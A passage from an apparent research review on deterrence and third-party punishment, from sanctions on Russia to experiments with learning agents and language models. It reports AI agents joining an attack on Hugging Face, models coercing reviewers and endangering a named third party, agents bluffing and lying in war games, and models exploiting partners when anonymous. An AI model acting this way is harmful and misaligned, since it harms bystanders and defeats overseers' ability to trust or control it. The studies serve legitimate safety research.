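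The case also lacks a comparison in which Russia faced the same opportunity without the threat, or with a more specific one. Russia had faced only limited sanctions after it seized Crimea in 2014, so it may have doubted the warning rather than decided that the gains were worth the penalty. Data on similar confrontations, including those that did not lead to an invasion, could help distinguish these explanations.

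### Holding a coalition together

In the deterrence condition, every punisher does the same harm, so total harm grows in proportion to the size of the coalition, but trade sanctions don't work this way. Suppose an aggressor sells oil for 100 and countries that buy 80% of it stop. If the remaining buyers take all the oil at a 20% discount, the aggressor loses only 20. If they stop buying too, it loses 100. The last fifth of the market therefore adds four times as much damage as the rest, but those countries also have the strongest reason to keep buying, because others' sanctions make the oil cheap. If they do, they are second-order free-riders who also get a discount. After Russia invaded Ukraine, its share of India's oil imports rose from around 2% to more than a third.

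Earlier work found that states imposing sanctions alone succeeded more often than coalitions, perhaps because states assemble coalitions for the hardest cases. Bapat and Morgan found the opposite in 2009 with data that included threats of sanctions.

A threat is also less believable if carrying it out would badly hurt the punisher. The European Union got more than 40% of its imported gas from Russia in 2021. Its governments quickly sanctioned Russian banks but at first put few restrictions on gas, and their ban on seaborne Russian oil took effect only in December 2022. Fear of nuclear war helps explain why they sent Ukraine weapons but not troops.

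An aggressor can exploit these differences by offering cheap fuel to one member of a coalition and threatening another. Every member state must agree to EU sanctions, so a single government can demand an exemption, as Hungary did for pipeline oil.

In a working paper on how wars spread, Ruggiero finds that when countries that might join a war are less willing to fight, wars are smaller but attacks are more frequent. His model also suggests that China has become less willing to fight over Taiwan, because it is more likely to face American opposition and less likely to get Russian support.

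Small attacks are especially likely to divide third parties, because each must decide whether the offence is serious enough to justify the losses it would suffer by punishing it. In January 2022, Biden said that a "minor incursion" into Ukraine might leave the allies arguing about how to respond. The White House quickly said that any Russian forces crossing the border would meet a severe response, but he had described a real weakness. An aggressor that takes one village at a time may never launch an attack that every coalition member agrees to punish.

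## Whether artificial agents punish on behalf of others

People and states punish aggressors because they are angry, fear being next or want a good reputation. A software agent may have none of these reasons. The chance that it punishes an attack it has seen (p in the deterrence condition) depends on its training and instructions. Researchers have studied two kinds of agent: programs that learn a game from scratch, and language models that read a description of a game and choose a move.

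### Agents that learn by trial and error

The earlier experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns to repeat those that earn more numerical reward. Such an agent starts with no notion that stealing is wrong, and it learns to punish only if punishing leads to reward.

In *Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) rewarded punishment directly. Their agents gathered berries in a simulated world where one kind was poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so the agents had trouble linking it to the berry. When the poisonous berry was taboo, eating it marked the eater, and other agents earned a reward for punishing anyone with the mark. With this taboo, agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better. They learned even better when a harmless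 berry was also taboo, because the pointless rule gave them more practice at punishing.

Punishers gained by punishing, so second-order free-riding could not arise in this experiment. Eating a poisonous berry also hurts the eater, so the experiment is more about teaching a useful habit than restraining an aggressor.

In *A Learning Agent That Acquires Social Norms from Public Sanctions in Decentralized Multi-Agent Settings*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2023) let agents work out the rules themselves. Every agent could see every punishment and learned from them to predict which behaviour the group disapproved of. Each also had a built-in motive to punish in line with the group. The agents developed shared norms, some of which helped the group. This resembles DeScioli and Kurzban's account of bystanders who all try to choose the same side. In both cases, because individuals try to match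 one another, the group can also converge on a useless rule.

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compares punishment by victims with punishment by third parties, and combines both with reputation and partner choice. Third-party punishment did not eliminate unjust punishment. Unjust punishment weakens deterrence, whether it comes from these agents or from the Ashoka students who punished cooperators.

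An evolutionary model can avoid second-order free-riding by adding an AI punisher that loses nothing when it punishes. In Cimpeanu and Han's game, punishers get 1 less than cooperators who don't punish for each defector they meet, and the AI punisher wouldn't have this disadvantage. The volunteer's dilemma would also disappear, because bystanders who lose nothing by speaking up (c = 0) never keep quiet, however many others are present.

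Assuming that punishers lose nothing by punishing removes most of what makes third-party punishment hard to explain. The assumption may be reasonable for a platform's own monitoring program, which can suspend an account at almost no expense. It is less reasonable for an agent that works for a company, since the company could lose a customer or face retaliation. Onlookers also learn nothing about a punisher's character when it has nothing to lose, and such a punisher has less reason to check that it has the right culprit.

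Much of the newer work uses language models. Experimenters don't have to reward these models for punishing during the experiment, because the models already have tendencies they acquired in training.

### Language models as bystanders

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested language models on a game in which three players start with 100 points each. One player takes points from another, gaining 30 while the victim loses 50. The model is the third player, and it can give up 6 points to take 30 from the thief or do nothing. In a separate game, the model has given a partner 50 points, which were doubled on the way, and the partner has given nothing back. The model can again give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner.

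Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. They ran each game 100 times per model. The last column is calculated from the rate in the first.

| Model | Punished a theft from a stranger | Punished its own ungenerous partner | Thief's expected gain after punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13% | 0.6 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 59% | 4% | 12.3 |
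| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 81% | 74% | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 90% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100% | 79% | 0 |

Most of these rates are far above the rate for people in Pedersen and colleagues' experiment, where 11 of 65 witnesses to a theft paid to punish. One bystander still cannot make the theft unprofitable, because the penalty only equals the gain. Two copies of o1 that each punished 59% of the time would take an average of 35.4 from the thief, which is more than the theft gains. But nobody tested two together, so we don't know whether each would leave the punishing to the other.

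Reasoning reduced cooperation in all four families of models that Li and Shirado tested, but its effect on punishment varied. It reduced punishment of the thief in the OpenAI and Google models. DeepSeek's reasoning model punished thieves slightly more often than its ordinary one, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet punished them slightly more often with extended thinking on.

GPT-4o almost always punished on a stranger's behalf and seldom on its own behalf, whereas Fehr and Fischbacher's human victims punished more than bystanders did. The offences differed, though, because the thief took something while the ungenerous partner only failed to give. GPT-4o may also have learned in training to defend others and to forgive slights to itself, but this experiment can't establish that.

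These rates probably overstate how readily a model would punish in practice. The prompt described a theft and offered only two options, punishing and doing nothing. Pedersen and colleagues criticized experiments on people for a similar reason. A human witness also gives up real money, while a language model's 6 points are only words in a prompt. Its answer may therefore reveal more about what it has learned to call fair than about what it would sacrifice for a stranger.

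### Whether the price of punishing matters

If models treat the points as a real loss, they should punish less when punishing costs more. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 60-trial task in which one player divided $30 with another, giving away between $10 and $15. The model acted as a judge. It could accept the division and receive $10, or pay between $0 and $10 out of that sum to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The other player kept what he was given.

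The penalty is severe enough that a judge need not use it often. A divider who shares equally keeps $15. If he keeps $20 and the judge punishes with probability p, he expects 20(1 − p), which is less than $15 when p is above 25%. If he keeps $16, the threshold is just over 6%. Both thresholds assume the judge never punishes an equal split.

Zhou and colleagues gave the task to five models and 54 people. The people punished less when the split was fairer and when punishing was more expensive. The GPT models came closest to this pattern, although they punished the most unequal splits more than people did. DeepSeek-V3 punished nearly all unequal splits, largely regardless of the price. Llama 3 also punished often, but its punishments varied less from case to case, while Qwen 2.5 rarely punished anyone.

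A bystander like DeepSeek-V3 is useful for deterrence because an aggressor cannot stop it from punishing by making punishment expensive. But this insensitivity to price could be wasteful or dangerous if the model will pay $9 to punish someone who kept one dollar too many. Qwen 2.5 would hardly deter anyone. An aggressor that knows which model each bystander runs on could wait until the only bystanders are ones unlikely to punish.

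The instructions may have encouraged punishment. They described an equal split as possibly fair and other splits as "not absolutely fair", required an emotional rating before the decision, and included a sample answer in which the judge punished. All the models received the same instructions, so these features don't explain the differences between models, but they make the overall level of punishment hard to interpret.

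### Personas and privacy

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, used agents built on GPT-4o to repeat Jordan and colleagues' experiment on punishment and trust. An uninvolved agent could pay $2 to take $6 from a player who had shared none of his $10. Another agent then decided how much money to entrust to the uninvolved agent.

The basic agents punished every time, even though Cross and colleagues had set the model to vary its answers considerably. Some agents declined to punish only when they were given personas, each with its own background and personality. When agents with personas were also prompted to think about their partners, they punished 64.8% of the time if the next player would learn of it and 48.9% if the decision was private. The selfish player's expected loss therefore fell from $3.9 to $2.9 when the bystander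 had no reputation to gain.

Cross and colleagues interpret the gap of 16 percentage points as the share of punishment that reputation explains, and the rest as evidence of an intrinsic motive. They offer this as a prediction about people, but it is weaker evidence about the agents themselves, because an agent's persona can determine in advance whether it punishes. Each agent described how it balanced trust and fairness against maximizing its own payoff, and this answer was included in the prompt for its decision. A population with more selfish personas would presumably have punished less in both conditions.

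For someone deploying agents, the increase from 65% to 100% without personas may matter more than the effect of privacy. A company's purchasing agent has a kind of persona, since its instructions specify whom it works for and what it should achieve. Those instructions rarely include protecting other companies' agents, so the basic agents' 100% rate is a poor guide to what a purchasing agent would do if it saw one supplier's agent threaten another.

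### Models as judges of reputation

A language model can contribute to community enforcement by judging who deserves a bad reputation, even if it punishes no one itself. In *How Large Language Models Judge and Influence Human Cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge people who helped or refused to help someone. The models largely agreed when the other person had a good reputation, but when that person had a bad one, judgments varied between models and sometimes within the same model.

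Those cases matter most for deterring an aggressor. A judge that lowers a good person's reputation for refusing to help a bad one repeats the flaw in image scoring and gives honest traders a reason to keep dealing with the aggressor. None of the leading eight rules does this. Pires and colleagues put the models' verdicts into an evolutionary model and found that the differences between them could substantially change how much cooperation survived. They also shifted the verdicts by changing the prompt.

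If everyone in a market relied on one model's verdicts, a single mistake could leave an innocent trader with no partners, as when Anna persuaded the whole market that Ben was a thief. Each mistake would do less damage if traders relied on different models, but those models would disagree about how to treat people with bad reputations, which would cause quarrels.

In Cross and colleagues' experiment, the agents that decided whom to trust sent 50% of their money to punishers and 41% to non-punishers. Among people, the gap had been 16 points. The agents made this distinction only because the prompt told them to consider what kind of person their partner was. Without that instruction, they ignored their partner's record and sent 48% to both. In the reputation condition, ignoring the record is as bad for deterrence as not having it. The record would also have helped these agents choose whom to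 trust, since punishers returned about 10 points more than non-punishers.

A second experiment by Cross and colleagues let agents act on gossip. Agents played a public goods game in groups of four, with new partners every round. After each round, they could send an anonymous note about a group member to that member's next partners. In one version, the new group could read the notes and exclude someone for a round if two members voted for it. This is close to community enforcement, since the voters are future partners.

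Gossip raised contributions, but the effect of adding the power to exclude depended on which extra question, if any, was in the prompt. Without one, exclusion made no significant difference. When agents first considered the best strategy for their long-term earnings, they contributed more if exclusion was possible, as people do. When they considered how they felt instead, they contributed less with exclusion than with gossip alone. Letting agents talk before each round increased contributions by about 7% over gossip and exclusion.

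### Punishment within a group

Experiments on peer punishment are only indirect evidence about bystanders, but they do show whether models direct penalties at the right targets.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose to join either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, and could spend one token to give another member one token or take three away.

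Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in the experiment that inspired the game, while GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens, gave five or fewer in 69% of its decisions, and chose the group with sanctions 28% of the time. Its written explanations sometimes included the argument that contributing nothing would maximize its payoff where nobody could impose a penalty.

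People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. Every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o's ratio of punishments to rewards rounded to 0.00. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether models that behave this way understand deterrence. However, in the groups run by the four ordinary models, nobody contributed five tokens or fewer, so there was no serious free-rider to punish. The reasoning models had many more free-riders and punished more relative to how often they rewarded, with ratios of up to 0.88.

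Rewards can also discourage free-riding, but they take more tokens than punishment. If all seven agents are in the group with sanctions, one that keeps its 20 tokens gains about 15.4. The other six can cancel this gain by spending just over five tokens on punishment. To cancel it with rewards, they would have to give contributors over 15 tokens more than they give free-riders. However, rewards only transfer tokens between agents, while each token spent on punishment destroys four. Rewards are less useful against attackers, because a group would have to keep rewarding every potential attacker for as long as that agent did not attack.

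Two studies from 2026 found that the option to punish did no good. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models that anyone can download, in a game with four players, 10 rounds and 20 tokens per round. Players could pay one token to take three from another player. In comparable human experiments, this option raised final contributions from about 3 tokens to about 15. The table gives Teo's results, with model size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The last column shows how much the punishment a player received changed with each additional token it contributed.

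| Size | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change in punishment per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | +0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | +0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | +0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | +0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

At three of the six sizes, the agents clearly punished generous players more than selfish ones. This was not retaliation, because agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next. At two of those sizes, the agents punished generous players more even in the first round, when there was nothing yet to retaliate against.

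Poorly targeted punishment does not fully explain the lower contributions. Contributions fell most at 3 billion parameters, where generosity made no difference to who was punished, but they also fell slightly at 32 billion, where the agents mostly punished the right players. Teo warns that the pattern of targeting was unstable and changed with the wording of the prompt. The program that read the agents' answers counted any answer it could not interpret as no punishment, so the true amount of punishment was probably higher. The paper is a working draft by a single author.

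Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, introduced SILICA, a set of experiments that compares the behaviour of groups of language-model agents with published results for people. It includes a public goods game with nearly the same payoffs as Teo's, but tests models from several families. Once punishment was possible, final contributions fell in four of the nine models that could be compared. The largest fall was 53% of the amount each agent could contribute. Contributions tended to fall more in models that spent more on punishment, and did not change in the two that never punished.

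That correlation doesn't establish that punishment caused the falls, since free-riding may also provoke punishment. Punishment also had less room to help than it does in human groups, where contributions usually shrink to around 15% of what people have by the tenth round. In eight of the eleven models with complete results, agents were still contributing at least 78% without the threat of punishment, and in several they were contributing almost everything. Where contributions are already at 100%, a new rule can only leave them unchanged or lower them. SILICA is therefore better evidence that these agents misuse punishment than that punishment would fail to restrain agents that were exploiting one another.

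### Prompts, memorised experiments and small models

SILICA's other results are reasons to distrust any single figure for how often models punish. Bin Tareaf changed details of the prompts one at a time. Changes that only presented the same information differently shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes of content, such as a new persona or an instruction to reason step by step, did so in 56 of 111. Listing the two moves of a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, and asking another model to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points.

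Li and Shirado's prompt always listed punishment first. This order cannot fully explain GPT-4o's 98% punishment rate, because punishment also came first in the game where GPT-4o punished only 13% of the time. But no version of the prompt reversed the order, so how much it contributed to the 98% is unknown. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 and o1-mini with different payoffs and with a prompt written as a story, and the contrast between the two models mostly remained. Large differences between models may therefore be more reliable than the exact rates.

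A model may also recognise a famous experiment and reproduce its published result. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People often reject offers below about a third. He changed the rules so that rejecting an offer earned 40 points, which made any lower offer worth rejecting. Only one of the twelve models moved its threshold to 40. Another rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as though applying the human threshold, which loses points in this game. A third model accepted every offer, even one of 10 points.

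Studies of third-party punishment have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues adapted Fehr and Fischbacher's work, and Cross and colleagues copied an experiment published in 2016, so GPT-4o's training data may have included the results it reproduced. A fairer test would change the game so that the familiar answer is wrong, for instance by making the victim pay most of the penalty. If a model still punished 98% of the time, it would be repeating a learned response, whereas stopping would show that it at least took into account how punishment affects the victim.

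The choice of models also limits these studies. Teo's and Bin Tareaf's largest had 32 billion parameters, and Bin Tareaf ran all of his on a single consumer graphics card. He switched off the reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models, and the one reasoning model he included completed only one run of the public goods game. Teo found that his agents ignored an announcement of the last round, but cites a benchmark in which larger models do defect at the end. A model that can't look one round ahead has little reason to use a penalty to change later behaviour, so failures at this size may not carry over to more capable systems.

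The third-party experiments used stronger models, GPT-4o and o1, but these are old too, since OpenAI released them in May and December 2024. The experiments support the claim that some language models of that period would choose to punish a thief when a prompt asked them to decide, but they provide very little evidence about what more recent agents do when they come across an attack in the middle of other work.

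### The attack on Hugging Face

More recent agents had such an opportunity in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August.

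That leaves about 500 that did not join, but staying out is not punishment. An agent that ignored the attack may have made it slightly less likely to succeed by withholding help, but it added nothing to what the attackers stood to lose. An agent that objected might have persuaded others to stop, and one that reported the attack to a human could have had the attackers shut down. We cannot tell from the number that joined how many of the others ignored the attack, objected to it or reported it.

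Reporting is probably the most useful response for a software bystander, because the bystander needs no power of its own and one report may be enough. If each of 500 bystanders had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 92%. But agents that run on the same model and have similar instructions are unlikely to decide independently. If that model tends not to report other agents, 500 copies may be little more likely than one to produce a report.

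## Whether language-model agents hold back when others can see or respond

A bystander who is certain to punish aggression still will not deter an aggressor who ignores that prospect. A human thief who notices a witness usually thinks of the possible consequences without being reminded. A language-model agent learns of witnesses only through its prompt or tools, and it may behave the same way whether or not they are present.

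To test whether language-model agents hold back when observed, an experimenter has to give the same agent the same opportunity with and without observers. Most researchers who have tried this used games in which the worst an agent can do is withhold cooperation. Their results are only indirect evidence about aggression, because an agent that shares more when watched might still attack in front of others, or might never attack at all.

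### Choices that go on the record

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, compared public with anonymous choices in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earned 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each model saw its opponent's recent moves and a public score between −5 and +5. In half the trials, the experimenters told the model that future opponents would see its choice, and that its own public score would rise by one if it cooperated and fall by one if it defected. In the other half, they told it the choice was anonymous.

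One study tested five small models that anyone can download. The three reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when the choice was public, and the two ordinary models 3.9 points more often. But at some opponent scores, the ordinary models cooperated more in private.

These models' behavior depended much more on an opponent's record than on their own. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones, and the ordinary models 37 percentage points more often. Neither group did much to avoid getting a bad record itself.

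Not holding back may still be sensible. If future opponents behaved like the reasoning models, each point in an agent's score would raise their cooperation rate by about 7 percentage points, and a defector ends up two points below a cooperator. Defecting would then gain an agent 1 or 2 points immediately but lose it about 0.4 to 0.5 points with each later opponent. Cooperating is therefore the better choice only if there are at least two to five later opponents. A model that expected fewer had no reason to hold back, and no later opponents appeared.

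When their choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against an opponent with a perfect score than against one with a score of 4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models were exploiting trustworthy partners when doing so could not hurt their own reputation.

The models also played 30 rounds against programs that followed either an extortionate or a generous strategy. Llama 3.1 cooperated 28 percentage points more often after its opponent had exploited it than after both had cooperated, whereas Qwen3 cooperated 93 points less often. An aggressor has no retaliation to fear from a target like Llama (r in the deterrence condition is zero or less), so any deterrence would have to come from third parties.

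Qwen3 often calculated which move would earn more in the current round and ignored the effect on later rounds. Jung and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen3's cooperation with generous opponents and with extortionate ones then grew from 53 to 80 points. A sentence in the prompt can therefore change how much weight a model gives later losses, which δ measures in the reputation condition. The same sentence did not help Llama.

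### Gossip that reaches later partners

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a longer future and a way to talk about one another. As in Nowak and Sigmund's model, a donor decided in each round whether to give up an amount c so that a recipient would gain a larger amount, b. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could neither repay a donor nor retaliate. In the gossip condition, the recipient sent everyone a message about what the donor had done, choosing one of five tones that ranged from praise to criticism. Later donors could read these messages before deciding whether to help.

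The experimenters instructed every agent to maximize its own long-term payoff. Without gossip, a selfish agent does best by never helping, because nobody else finds out whether it helped. With gossip and no known last round, helping can be worthwhile if δ is at least c/b. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no known last round.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
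| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Each figure is an average of five runs, and the runs behind the three lowest figures in the gossip column varied a lot. Even so, the effect is far larger than the one Jung and colleagues found. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but agents in the donation game actually met later partners who had read about them.

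When the agents knew which round was the last, the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to help, even when gossip was allowed, while some of the ordinary models went on helping. Cooperation also tended to fall when later payoffs counted for less. The reasoning models therefore seem to cooperate because a good reputation earns them higher payoffs later. This adds to the findings of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, because a model that free-rides in one game may cooperate in another where others can hold its record against it. Such a model may also stop holding back just before its last task, or when it could gain more from one attack than it would lose afterwards.

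Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never helped anyone. The others helped it less and less as its record of refusals grew. When reporting a refusal, reasoning models mostly criticized the donor, while ordinary models mostly made neutral comments, which give later partners less reason to shun that donor.

In another test, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two, partly because they checked the messages against their own experience. This defence would be weaker against an agent that attacks only once, because only one victim could contradict its account.

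When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a simple good-or-bad label, a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they also told the agents which number meant good. Even then, several models did worse than they had with messages.

Nobody in the donation game can attack, and an agent that shuns a bad donor keeps the c it would have given up by donating. The experiment shows that gossip can lead selfish models to help one another. It doesn't test whether gossip would stop an agent from taking something by force, or whether others would still shun an agent they were afraid of.

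### When partners judge the group

Gossip restrains an agent only if its partners hold that agent responsible. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) studied agents that also belonged to groups. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spent ten rounds dividing points between a member of their own group and an outsider. Each agent then made separate decisions in which it could keep some of the ten points for itself.

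The group name alone made agents give their own side about 2 points more than the other side. A history of dealings between the groups added 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models tested. The models extended this favouritism to strangers who had the same group names but no history. Chen then wrote artificial histories. Favouritism nearly vanished when the groups in these histories had treated everyone equally, and it reversed when an agent's own group had favoured the other side.

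Judging agents by their group's record weakens deterrence because the attacker bears only part of the loss. In the earlier example of the reputation condition, an attacker whose record every partner knows loses 18. If partners judged him by the average record of a group of four, he would lose about 4.5, and an attack that gained 10 would still leave him better off. The other three members would bear the rest of the loss, although they took no part in the attack.

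Larger models avoided this mistake when the individual's record was clear. Between a stingy member of their own group and a generous outsider, 11 models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured the group member. After one member was disgraced, agents gave less to that member but not to the rest of the group. When members of an agent's own group had turned on it, a public reprimand from bystanders in the group did more to repair relations than an apology or compensation from the culprits.

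Chen's work also helps with the earlier doubt about whether points in a prompt mean anything to a model, because the models did react to giving something up, although only in a game. The group name alone typically produced a gap of about 6 points when agents could not keep any points, but only about 2 when they could.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most recent model in the study, divided points evenly in 590 of 592 responses after real rounds of play. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also showed almost no favouritism. But groups of such agents produce no unfair history for a model to react to, and Astra responded strongly when Chen gave it an artificial history of groups favouring their own members. Even splits among well-behaved agents are therefore weak evidence of how these models would treat an agent with a bad record.

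### Agents that can attack one another

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, studied agents that can make a hostile move. Like those in the berry-gathering experiment, these agents are reinforcement-learning programs, not language models. Ten of them collect apples, which grow back more slowly as fewer remain and not at all in areas stripped bare. Each agent can fire a beam that removes another from the game for a while. Earlier research found that agents in this game first strip the field and then learn to fire at rivals, which leaves more apples for themselves.

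Wu and Silva let the agents form opinions of those they could see. Taking one of the last apples or firing at an agent in good standing counted against an agent, while leaving one of the last apples counted in its favour. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation did not count either way. In some versions, agents also shared their opinions with nearby agents or with everyone.

Agents with reputations spent less time out of the game than agents without them. They also collected more apples, averaging over 110 each compared with about 50. So aggression fell when it damaged the aggressor's reputation.

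Gossip did not cause this fall. Agents that kept their opinions to themselves were about as peaceful as those that shared them locally, and slightly more peaceful than those that shared them with everyone. Sharing with everyone did help agents aim their beams at those with bad reputations. Wu and Silva suggest that agents with bad reputations may then have been removed repeatedly, which would explain why apples were less equally distributed in that version.

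Wu and Silva also added each agent's reputation to the reward it was learning to maximize, so an agent would avoid a bad reputation even if other agents never treated it differently. A language-model agent has no built-in reward for reputation unless a developer adds one. The reputation rules also protected the apples, so agents may have had less to gain by removing a rival. The study is good evidence that learning agents attack less when an attack directly lowers their reward, but weak evidence that other agents' reactions would be enough to restrain them.

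### Seeing a target and being seen

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), visibility had the opposite effect on attacks. Twenty GPT-5 mini agents built up industry and military forces while drawing on a shared natural resource. If the resource ran out, everyone lost. An agent could attack a neighbour with fewer military units and take some of its industry. In half of 96 runs, agents could see what their neighbours owned.

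Agents made almost three times as many attacks when they could see their neighbours' holdings. Suppose an agent has 6 military units. If it can see that one neighbour has 2 and another has 7, it can attack the weaker one, lose 2 units and take up to 4 units of industry. If it can't see their holdings, it may attack the stronger one by mistake, so it has more reason to attack neither.

Telling an agent how well its targets can defend themselves is a different treatment from telling it that others can see its own conduct. Information about targets raises the expected gain from attacking (g), because the attacker can choose a victim who can't resist. Visibility of the agent's own conduct raises q, the chance that third parties will know about the attack. A platform may therefore invite attacks by publishing how well each agent can defend itself, and discourage them by publishing who attacked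 whom.

When agents could see their neighbours' holdings, they attacked more, yet runs in which several agents survived to the end became about twice as common. Runs also lasted longer, which gave agents more time to attack. On average, 55% of agents survived with or without the information. Without it, 39 of 48 runs ended with nearly all agents extinct. Military units can use up the shared resource, and fighting destroys them, so the extra attacks may have helped to preserve it. Bhandary and colleagues ran each combination of settings only once, so the average over many settings is more reliable than any single comparison.

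A further experiment came closer to testing audience costs. Agents announced whether they would attack and whom, and in some runs each agent could see how often its neighbours' past announcements had been true. Showing these records barely changed the number of attacks, which is unsurprising, since an agent hurt its record by making an empty threat but not by carrying out an attack it had announced.

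Visible records did not reduce lying overall either. Even without permission to lie, agents' actions differed from their announcements 44% of the time, mostly because they threatened and then did nothing or attacked someone else. Agents rarely promised peace and then attacked, and they did so even less when records were visible. But each agent saw its neighbours' records and had to infer that they could see its own. An agent that did not infer this had no reason to fear being caught bluffing.

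### Threats between language-model agents

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested coercion directly by instructing one agent to use it to get a flawed request past a reviewing agent. The first agent could make trouble for the reviewer or put a named person at risk of financial or reputational harm. Six models played the first agent and three played the reviewer, in three kinds of review.

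How often the first agent made threats depended mostly on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made them in nearly every run. Across these reviews and a separate negotiation, Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. The Claude models held back whether or not anyone was watching, so a model's training may matter more here than what third parties would do to it.

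In 64% to 91% of their runs, the three models that threatened most also took steps that raised the risk to the named person, a third party who had done nothing to either agent. The aggressor used this person as a hostage, whereas third parties in the deterrence condition are a danger to the aggressor.

Reviewers seem to have seldom given in to coercion. The instruction to coerce raised the approval rate by 5.7 percentage points on average, compared with 31.2 points for an instruction to deceive. The 5.7-point figure may be too high, because coercers could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats, won approval 18% of the time, as often as Kimi K2.6 and more often than Gemini or Grok.

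No reviewer cited a threat as its reason for approving a request. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they identified the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it had not affected their decision. They did this even when rejecting the request put the named person at risk. But Smith and colleagues point out that the first agent nearly always argued its case as well, so reviewers who approved may have given in to the threat while appearing to accept the argument.

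Threats were more effective in a negotiation over the time of a meeting. Agents instructed to coerce got their preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% for agents told to negotiate fairly. But 44.7% of the coercers' negotiations ended without a meeting, often because the coercer rejected a compromise the target had offered. Coercion is therefore worthwhile only for an agent that values its first choice much more than a compromise.

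If threats work as rarely as they did in the reviews, it should be easy to remove the incentive to make them. Suppose approval is worth 100 to an agent and threatening raises its chance of approval by 5.7 percentage points. The threat is then worth 5.7 on average, so a penalty of 12 imposed half the time, which averages 6, would outweigh it. This would deter an agent that weighs gains against losses, but perhaps not one that threatens because it was instructed to.

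Smith and colleagues measured what models do when instructed to coerce and what the models gain by it. Nobody outside the pair could punish a coercer in these experiments, and the study did not compare observed threats with unobserved ones, so the results do not show whether third parties can deter coercion. Experimenters could test this by adding an observer that can report the coercer, and telling the coercer about the observer in only half of the runs.

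### Simulated crises between states

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of states and found that several models tended to escalate conflicts. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts their design to more realistic conflicts. According to *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), research on war games often finds a strong tendency to escalate, but also large differences between models.

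The clearest evidence on reputation comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 crises between two nuclear powers. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and separately chose an actual one, so they could bluff. They also had a record of their opponent's past behaviour, in which recent moves counted most but serious betrayals did not fade. Each player could therefore build a reputation with the other for keeping its word.

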